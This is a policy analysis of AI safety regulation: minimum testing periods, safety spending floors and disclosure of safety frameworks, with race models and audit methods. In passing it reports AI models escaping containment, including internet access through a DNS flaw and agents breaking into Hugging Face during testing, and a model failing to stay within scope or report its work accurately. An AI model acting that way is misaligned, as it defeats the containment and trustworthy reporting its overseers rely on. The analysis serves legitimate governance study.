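A developer's employees usually use a model before the public does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5 ended only after the model was in wide use inside the company. If a minimum testing period is required only before public release, an untested model can spend weeks writing code and handling internal data.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company let a limited number of staff use a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model behaved badly in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

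Staff use exposes the company to a model it does not fully understand, which is a reason to test the model first. But staff use also revealed the failures, so banning it until testing was over would have lost the most informative test. A rule could require a short set of tests before a small, monitored group of employees gets access, then count the weeks of monitored use towards the minimum testing period before public release.

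Long tasks also limit how much a company can shorten testing by spending more. If a model works on a single task for three days, the first results take three days even if the company runs a thousand copies at once, and retesting after each repair takes another three. The minimum sensible testing period therefore grows as models work for longer without supervision.

The pauses that followed were in training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting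 worrying activity.

The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails* reports that a research model then got onto the internet anyway and reached an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and permanently abandoned the research model. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* traces the model's internet access to a flaw involving DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

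During that second pause OpenAI also held back a finished product. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, meaning a model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* places the decision amid a run of reports about agents misbehaving, which would have made a careless launch damaging. But the decision also had a downside for OpenAI, which announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it typically shows new products.

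OpenAI has since made the practice more formal. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company says that its stricter requirements slow its releases. It gives no minimum number of days for either review, and its own committees make the decisions. An earlier version of the idea appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which required safeguards during development for a model at the highest danger level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

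OpenAI stopped each time because a test or an incident had gone badly, not because a rule set a minimum testing period, and it resumed when it judged its safeguards ready. A competitor could look at the same evidence and carry on. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. A minimum period would add a delay that did not depend on the company's own judgment, but it could not replace a standard like the one Astra failed. With only a thirty-day minimum, the developer could have released the same flawed model once the period ended.

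### A 30-day window, worked through

Suppose a rule requires 30 days between giving testers access to a model and releasing it, and their tests take ten days. The model fails on day 10. The developer spends six days repairing it, and the testers run all the tests again from day 17 to day 26. This time the model passes, four days before its release on day 30.

The outcome depends on what the rule requires after a failed test. If the clock keeps running and the rule does not require a retest, the developer can release an untested repair on day 30. If the clock restarts with each repaired version, the release moves to day 46. A third option is to let the clock keep running but require the final version to pass.

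| Failures before a clean result | No rerun required | Clean result required | Clock restarts with each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| One | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 46 |
| Two | Day 30 | Day 42 | Day 62 |

A full restart, which looks like the strictest rule, adds 16 days for every repair. A developer that found a moderate flaw on day 25 would be tempted to leave it alone, or to ask the testers not to look too hard. Requiring a clean result instead adds no time for the first repair and only the time the work takes for the second. It also rewards a developer for handing over a model early and in good condition. The full restart is better kept for changes that make the model more capable.

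A lapse clause could let the developer in the same example release the model before testing is complete. Suppose the law allows 30 days for everything, including the rerun, and the government tester is too busy to start for eight days. The first run then ends on day 18, the repair on day 24, and the rerun would end on day 34. On day 30 the developer may release the repaired model after only six of the ten days of retesting. A single ten-day extension, of the kind Khan proposes, would leave enough time to finish the rerun.

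A window like this delays every release, but it need not reduce the number of releases. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days. Without a rule, it releases models on days 0, 60, 120 and so on, six a year. With a 30-day window, it releases them on days 30, 90, 150 and so on, still six a year. Each model is still the company's newest product for 60 days, because its successor is also delayed by 30 days. Even a company that finished a model every 20 days could maintain its release rate by overlapping the windows.

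This works only if there are enough testers. If six companies each finished a model every 60 days, three new models a month would need testing, and on average three would be under test at any time. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month so far. Evaluations differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but without more staff CAISI would probably miss some of its deadlines.

A testing period would reduce the number of releases if work on the next model had to wait for the last one to come out. A company that needed customer feedback before training a successor would lose 30 days in every cycle, and its six releases a year would become four. Releases could also fall if the testing period had to end before staff could use a model, because developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. OpenAI's blueprint describes early signs of AI development speeding itself up.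 A testing period before staff use could therefore slow all later models, which a developer would see as the rule's main drawback and some advocates of slower development as its main benefit.

### Defenders, foreign rivals and idle days

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so holding it back for 30 days also delays repairs. Early access for vetted defenders would solve much of this problem, and the leading developers already release to selected partners first. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to get that access. The objection to a waiting period is strongest when attackers can already get a similar model elsewhere. In that case, though, the new release also adds less danger, so the rule could allow a shorter window for a model that scores no higher than one already on sale.

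Opponents of a slowdown also argue, as CBS News reports, that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. A testing period is a mild restriction because a company can keep training its next model in the meantime, and the 30-day delays do not accumulate across releases. An American developer whose public models were four months ahead of Chinese ones would be about three months ahead under the rule. If its lead were only two weeks, customers would see the Chinese model first, and there would be strong pressure to shorten the testing period.

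Applying the rule to every model sold in the United States would remove that disadvantage in the American market but not abroad. TechCentral notes that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, published its latest model openly on the theory that security comes from broad access. A developer cannot recall an open model, so testing before release matters more for it than for a closed one. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested GLM-4.6 before its staff used it widely. The partner it named was an academy under a Chinese ministry, and their joint work covered "general safety issues". Chinese developers may therefore accept a testing period in principle, even if they would not accept an American tester.

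A fixed testing period can waste time once the tests are over. In the example above, a model that passed first time would sit unused for 20 days. A rule could allow early release, but then the minimum would be only as long as the shortest set of tests that the testers would call complete, and the developer would press them to shorten the tests. Testers could instead spend the remaining time on open-ended attacks, since GPT-4's testers were reportedly still finding dangerous abilities after two months. The case for a long minimum is weak unless the rule also requires a minimum number of hours of work. The EU Code's example of 20 business days comes closest to this, because it counts working time.

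### Matching the tested model to the released one

An examiner can check the length of a testing period from access logs. The tester's own log should be the main record, because the developer has a reason to overcount the days. It would record when the first successful request went through, which version answered, and the days when the service was down or the quota ran out. If a tester had an account for 30 days but lost six to outages and four to an exhausted quota, the developer would have provided 20 days and would have to provide ten more.

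Checking that the company released the model it had tested is harder. The developer could file a hash of the model with the self-regulatory body at the start. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does. The developer would file another hash at release, together with a list of the filters, tools and standing instructions in use. Matching hashes would show that the two files were identical. An examiner could then check a statement like xAI's that it released the version from its final round of tests.

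Hashes would often differ for innocent reasons. Companies commonly store a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file but has little effect on behaviour. A mismatch should therefore require an explanation, but should not by itself prove a breach. The developer would list each change made since testing, and the examiner would decide whether any of them should have restarted the testing period.

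A hash also doesn't prove that customers are getting the file the developer registered. To check this, the examiner can buy ordinary access and compare the model's behaviour with that of the tested version. Suppose the tested version refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the version on sale refuses 900. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one percentage point, so a five-point gap would justify inspecting the company's servers. The requests must stay secret, or the developer could train the model on them, and the examiner should use accounts that the company can't link to its regulator.

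## Safety spending floors and what economic models and company accounts show

A safety spending floor would require a developer to commit money or computing power, whereas a minimum testing period requires time. Thomas ties the floor to revenue but doesn't give a percentage, and no law sets one. A standards body would therefore have to choose the percentage, decide what it was a percentage of, and define "safety".

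### Revenue, research, computing power or staff

Revenue is the obvious base for a safety spending floor because auditors already check it, but the floor could also be a share of research spending, computing power or staff. The table applies a 5% floor to two invented developers, one that sells AI products to millions of customers and a younger laboratory that mostly does research.

| Base for a 5% floor | Large seller | Research laboratory |
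|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.5 billion (of $50 billion) | $100 million (of $2 billion) |
| Research spending | $1 billion (of $20 billion) | $600 million (of $12 billion) |
| Spending on computing power | $1.5 billion (of $30 billion) | $500 million (of $10 billion) |
| Staff | 400 people (of 8,000) | 50 people (of 1,000) |

A revenue floor would cost the seller 25 times as much as the laboratory, although the laboratory's research budget is more than half the size of the seller's and it could train a dangerous model before selling anything. A developer that gave its models away would owe almost nothing. Companies with other businesses are another problem. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising, so a 5% floor would be $17.5 billion. If the floor covered only AI revenue, Google would have to decide how much of the income from a search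 page with an AI-written answer came from AI, and it would have an incentive to choose a low figure.

Research spending tracks danger more closely, since it pays for new capabilities. But a safety floor set as a share of research spending would favour companies that copy. A developer that trained its model on a rival's outputs would spend less on research and so be required to spend less on safety. Companies could also lower their floor by relabelling research as product engineering.

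Computing power is harder to disguise because a company can count it in chip-hours. But some useful safety work, such as reading transcripts or planning for emergencies, needs few chips, so a computing floor would steer companies towards projects that need many.

The experts surveyed in 2023 endorsed a minimum share of staff for safety work, but AI has since made headcount a poor measure of research effort. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, September 2026) that about 30,000 AI agents were on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A company could keep 5% of its employees on safety but give them only 1% of its agents.

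### Why two rivals underspend

The economic case for a floor starts from the race to the bottom that Hassabis described. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race.

In one economic model, two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. If it causes a disaster, both get 0.

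Suppose neither team knows how able it or its rival is, and both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by *ε*, for a loss of *ε*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If *μ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

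The table follows this example through four situations.

| Situation | Safety of A and B | Value to A | Value to B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Only A is careful | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 43% |
| Both obey a floor of 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% |
| A secretly breaks the floor | 0.75 and 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 20% |

When A is careful alone, it gives up most of its chance of winning and barely reduces the danger, because B usually wins. A common floor slows both teams equally, so each still wins half the time, and both are much better off than with no rule. But A can gain a little by cheating, and its best choice is to cut safety to about 0.75, which doubles the chance of disaster. A floor therefore needs someone to check compliance, even if every company wants the rule.

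The result depends heavily on the two constants. If ability counts for twice as much (*μ* = 2), or if a team minds losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), both teams choose complete safety without a rule. Zuckerberg's claim that developers already have strong incentives to be careful implies that the real race resembles these cases. More competitors raise the chance of disaster, which is 80% with five teams and the original constants.

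Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about their abilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns only its own ability or if both abilities are public. This is a problem for a standards body that publishes spending figures, since they could reveal who is ahead. A floor of 0.9 that both teams obeyed would keep the risk at 10% or less whatever they knew.

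The size of the penalty for caution depends on how quickly research slows when it loses computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. By Gan's formulas, cutting capability research from 50% to 40% of computing power would delay the end of that period by about 1.3 months. That delay would let a rival a few weeks behind take the lead, but not one two months behind.

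### How much society should be willing to pay

The race model explains why companies spend too little on safety but doesn't estimate how much would be enough. The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right amount for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000).

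How much to spend on safety depends on how much risk the money removes. In his main case, Jones assumed a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, with the danger arriving in ten years. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gave no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

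Optimal spending varies considerably but stays large when one assumption is changed at a time. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3% of GDP, and assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, rather than 50%, lowers it to 7.2%. Including one future generation the same size as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs.

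In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. Jones tests for this by multiplying the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the main case) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to avoid the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending is worthwhile if the result exceeds 1, and in the main case it is 3. If safety spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

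Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similar figure using a different method. They estimated that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the very low probabilities associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they assumed that the payment would eliminate the risk, so their figure is the value of a perfect remedy. They call present underinvestment "colossal", but that conclusion depends on a remedy being available to buy.

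None of these estimates shows how much a company should spend. If six developers each had $50 billion in revenue, a 5% floor would require them to spend $15 billion in total, or about 0.05% of American GDP. A floor on developers could not produce spending close to Jones's figures, and he ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. His work supports the view that present spending is probably too low, but a standards body can't use it to choose between 5% and 10%.

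### Money spent and risk reduced

Jones had to assume how effective safety spending would be, as anyone building this kind of model must, because nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. A spending floor regulates only how much a developer spends, not how effective the spending is.

Gan assumed that safety spending has diminishing returns: half of what a developer normally learns about safety comes without dedicated computing power, for instance from studying models already in use, and the rest grows with the square root of the safety budget. Under these assumptions, doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% produces only about a fifth more safety knowledge. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is not a forecast, Gan calculated that raising the share to 14.8% throughout would lower the chance to 58%.

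Timing also mattered, though less. A developer could put 25.8% into safety during the first 30% of the capability gains and then drop back to 5%, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 52% for the same loss of service to customers. Early research helps at every later stage, so a constant percentage is a wasteful floor in this model.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, proposes the opposite schedule. Its floor would start at 5% of computing power and rise to around 25%. The main reason for starting low is to limit the harm the rule does while auditors learn how to apply it. The group also argues that time is more valuable late in development, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, saving safety computing for later could be worthwhile only if safety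 research became more than three times as productive over the period. That might happen, given how much research AI already does, but the evidence to settle this doesn't exist.

A spending floor would also fail to count some of the most expensive precautions. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its October 2026 registration statement for selling shares to the public, reported delaying releases and limiting early access to some models for safety reasons. These measures cost the company sales, which no spending account would record. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would not have counted either. A budget also can't make a company use what it has bought. OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it was idle during the Hugging Face break-in.

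Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both less likely to misbehave and easier to sell. A developer could meet a safety spending floor with such work without falling behind its rivals. This would let it comply at little commercial cost, but the required spending would also speed up the race between developers.

### What developers have promised and spent

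The best-known commitment is OpenAI's. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that its share had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

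The wording of the pledge would have made a breach hard to prove. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it bought afterwards. If its computing power doubled every six months, the same amount would have been 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. The four years also run until July 2027, and OpenAI never said publicly which work would count or how much of it had to be done each year.

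Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for more in *Science* in 2024, calling for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That category is much wider than the work of OpenAI's superalignment team, so a company could meet the target and still spend very little on keeping control of advanced AI.

Anthropic has published the clearest recent figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes computing allocation as one of three measures that would let outsiders follow what developers are doing. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability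 work. The figures also cover only one week and depend on staff labelling their projects as best they could.

Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. If that still held in 2026, safety research's 6% share of research computing would be about 3.6% of all computing, below a 5% floor of the kind the AI Futures Project proposes. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so the safety share would be about $200 million for the quarter, excluding salaries. By this rough arithmetic, a company with a strong reputation for safety could fail a modest floor.

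Published papers give a rougher indication of safety spending across the industry. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. This share can't be used as a measure of spending, because companies keep much of their research private and a paper can cost a thousand dollars or a hundred million.

### A floor on health insurers

The United States has enforced a spending floor in another industry, health insurance, since 2011. The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers, and at least 85% of premiums from large employers, on medical care and improving its quality. This share is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

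Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims, and the rule limits its margin to 20% of premiums. It can comply by refunding $10, cutting the premium to $87.50 or letting claims rise to $80. Letting claims rise can be the most profitable choice because higher claims allow a larger margin. An insurer with $80 in claims can charge $100 and keep $20, while one with $100 in claims can charge $125 and keep $25.

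Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone compared insurers that were different distances below the new thresholds when the rule began in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019). Claims costs rose almost one for one with an insurer's distance below the threshold, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. Insurers had complied by paying out more. Premiums did not change, although the rule's supporters had wanted lower prices.

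This is partly encouraging for AI safety, because a safety floor is meant to raise spending and the insurers below the minimum did raise theirs. But claims costs can rise because of higher medical prices or laxer checks on bills, as well as more care. Similarly, a developer below a dollar floor could raise its spending by doubling the pay of its existing safety researchers. If every developer had to spend more at once and the number of qualified people stayed the same, much of the money would probably go toward competing for them with higher pay.

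Insurers also stretched the definitions, although medical bills are much easier to define than safety expenses. In 2022 the federal health department tightened the rule because some insurers were counting overheads such as office space and marketing as spending on quality. An insurer that owns clinics can also pay them more and collect the profit there. Similarly, Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so the price it charged itself for computing would affect whether it met a safety spending floor set in dollars.

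### One company's accounts under three definitions

The developer with $50 billion in revenue would have to spend $2.5 billion on safety under a 5% floor. The table shows an invented set of accounts under narrow, middle and broad definitions of safety.

| Expense | Amount | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping models honest and under control | $0.4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
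| Red teaming and tests for dangerous abilities | $0.3 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluators and research grants | $0.1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse filters and monitoring of AI agents | $0.9 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | $0.3 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions and avoid errors | $1.5 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary IT security, privacy and legal compliance | $0.6 billion | No | No | Yes |
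| Content moderation and customer complaints | $0.4 billion | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **$4.5 billion** | **$0.8 billion** | **$2.0 billion** | **$4.5 billion** |
| **Share of revenue** | | **1.6%** | **4.0%** | **9.0%** |

The same company misses the floor by $1.7 billion or $500 million, or clears it by $2 billion, depending on the definition of safety spending. Under the broad definition, it could cut its safety research to zero and still comply, since the remaining $4.1 billion in qualifying spending is well above the floor.

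The middle definition looks like a reasonable compromise, and it includes the filters and monitoring that would have mattered most in this year's incidents. But filters run on every customer request, so spending on them rises with sales even if they don't improve. The company could also close its $500 million gap by reclassifying a third of its instruction-following work as "control", which an outsider would struggle to dispute.

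Under the narrow definition, the company would have to triple its spending. If each new researcher costs $1 million in salary and uses another $1 million of computing power, the missing $1.7 billion would pay for 850 people. Hiring that many in a year would be hard for one company and harder for six at once, so a narrow floor should start low or rise over several years.

In the meantime, a developer that missed the floor by $500 million could pay that sum to an independent research fund, much as insurers pay refunds. This would be better than rushing the money into poor projects before the end of the year. The AI Futures Project would similarly let companies donate safety computing power to outside nonprofits. The fund's managers would need to be independent of its donors, and the standards body would have to stop companies from taking credit for grants that came back to them as contracts.

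### Checking the figures

Ordinary audited accounts wouldn't show whether a company had met its safety spending floor. Auditors check revenue and total research spending, but accounting rules contain no category for AI safety. Anthropic's registration statement separates computing power for paying customers from everything else, and Gan quotes the company as planning computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A standards body would first have to define common spending categories, with examples of what each includes and excludes, and require members to use them in their accounts from the start of the year.

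A company's own systems can supply evidence of how it uses its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the kind of work. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. An examiner could compare the log with the number of chips the company owns or rents, since chips running unlogged jobs would appear idle in the log.

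Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand companies that are trying to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%. They aim to verify a slowdown in capability research, which would move a much larger share of computing power than a small safety floor would. If the error means six percentage points of all computing power, it would exceed a 5% floor but be tolerable for a 25% floor.

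The log also doesn't show what each job was for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to escape it. They would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they ignore work that uses little computing power. Under their approach, doubtful work wouldn't count toward a safety spending floor. Anthropic used much the same rule in counting its sample week.

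The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this sorting by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from any work that counts towards the floor. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Examiners would only have to check that the company had published the work. But safety researchers might avoid testing the company's real systems, because publication would reveal details of those systems. The group would allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture and let auditors grant more, case by case, as long as any advance in capabilities became public.

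Companies can also choose when to measure. Anthropic reported a single week, and a developer whose compliance depended on one week could schedule its largest safety experiments for it. A rule should require logs for the whole year and let the examiner pick the weeks to inspect after they have passed. The examiner could then randomly sample jobs labelled as safety, read the code and interview the people who ran them. If 20 of 100 sampled jobs were not safety work, and the jobs were of similar size, a company that reported 6% would have spent about 4.8%, just below a 5% floor.

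## Public disclosure of safety protocols and what scored comparisons show

Publishing a safety protocol costs a developer far less than meeting a minimum safety budget would, and three American states already require publication by law. Outsiders can then see what a company has promised, but they can tell whether it keeps its promises only if the rule makes it publish enough information to check.

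### What a developer would have to publish

A disclosure rule could require a company to publish its safety framework, a report on each model with its test results and the reasons for releasing it, and a report on each incident.

Outsiders learn most by comparing a developer's safety framework with its model reports. For example, if a framework requires stricter filters for any model that scores above 60% on a test of virology skill, and a report gives a score of 72%, readers know to look for those filters. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards against "severe" risks, readers can't use a test score to show that the developer broke its promise.

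| Document | What an outsider needs in it | What the company could fairly withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Each danger covered, the test and score that trigger action, the action, who decides, and the date of and reason for every change | Security details that would help a thief |
| Model report | The version tested, a result for every test in the framework, the effort behind each test, the names of outside testers and the reasons for release | Test questions, hazardous technical details, training methods |
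| Incident report | What the model did, when it began, when staff noticed, whom it affected and what the company has changed | Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, private data about victims |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists four grounds for cutting material from a public risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Intellectual property is the loosest, because a company can call almost anything about a model proprietary. Anthropic counts a report as "significantly redacted" if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A common rule could adopt that test and require companies to mark each cut and give the ground for it. Only someone who has read the full text could judge whether a cut was justified.

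### Two attempts to grade the documents

The nonprofit SaferAI produced the most detailed scoring of safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 developers that had kept the promise, first made at the Seoul summit, to publish a framework. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one.

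The SaferAI team scored companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it left the practice out and 100% if it set an exemplary standard. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

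The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the low totals matter less than where the companies lost points. Ten of the 12 described at least moderately well how they would decide whether to release a model, but none scored as high as 25% for defining the risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%. Readers could therefore learn much about how a company would make its decision but very little about how much risk would make it refuse.

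It is hard to tell how far other scorers would agree, because the process didn't measure independent agreement. One researcher gave the first scores in three of the four subject areas, and another did the fourth, governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all 780 scores, starting from the ones already given, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The team published its reasoning and the supporting quotations for every score, so readers can dispute any of them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

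The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers conduct and company policy as well as frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. They chose their own weights, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so a C could mean that every grader gave the company a C or that half gave it a B and half a D.

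| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F |
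| Mistral | Not scored | F | F |

The two rankings of frameworks nearly match, but the second is weaker confirmation of the first than it looks, because the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The companies had also revised their frameworks between the two exercises. Scorers using other criteria have disagreed much more. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta had spelled out how disasters might happen, while Google's wording gave it more discretion. The rating project AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

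Some of the institute's grades depend on things other than a company's precautions. Although Z.ai and Alibaba have never published frameworks, each got a D− in that category, largely because Chinese regulation already constrains them. Two of the 37 indicators record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

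### Checking companies against their own promises

A company that makes a firm promise and breaks it can outscore one that promised less and did more. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model report. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework also contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, had no such thresholds and replaced a firm commitment to outside red teaming of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outside teams fuller versions of its publications.

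Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer. One threshold had applied to AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates" and let the company weigh its rivals' risks when justifying a release. Neither company explained its changes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that both may have improved their internal practice while simplifying the public text, and readers can't rule that out from the text.

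Anthropic has documented its changes better, and its records show how a company can stay compliant by editing its policy. In its archive of past versions, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic elicitation methods. The next version extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025 the company put its stricter security standard into effect for the first time. That same month it amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Anyone who checked its conduct against the text then in force would have found no breach, and would have needed the previous text to see that the standard had become easier to meet.

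A high grade for risk assessment does not rule out a safety failure during testing. The institute's panel ranked OpenAI first in that area because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. The month the Index came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face. The panel had graded how much OpenAI tested, and no indicator in that area covered how safely it ran the tests.

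### How Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

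Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The other recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Since 2024, the old promise had included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. The table shows what changed for Anthropic's most capable future models.

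| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause unless safeguards are adequate | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| All have strong safeguards | Pause unless safeguards are adequate | Match them, with a delay if necessary |
| One is going ahead without them | May lower its safeguards | May go ahead and must publish its reasoning |
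| It can't tell | Pause unless safeguards are adequate | May go ahead and must publish its reasoning |

The last row matters most, because Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Its default used to be strong safeguards, which it needed evidence to lower. It now keeps its present safeguards unless it has evidence for raising them.

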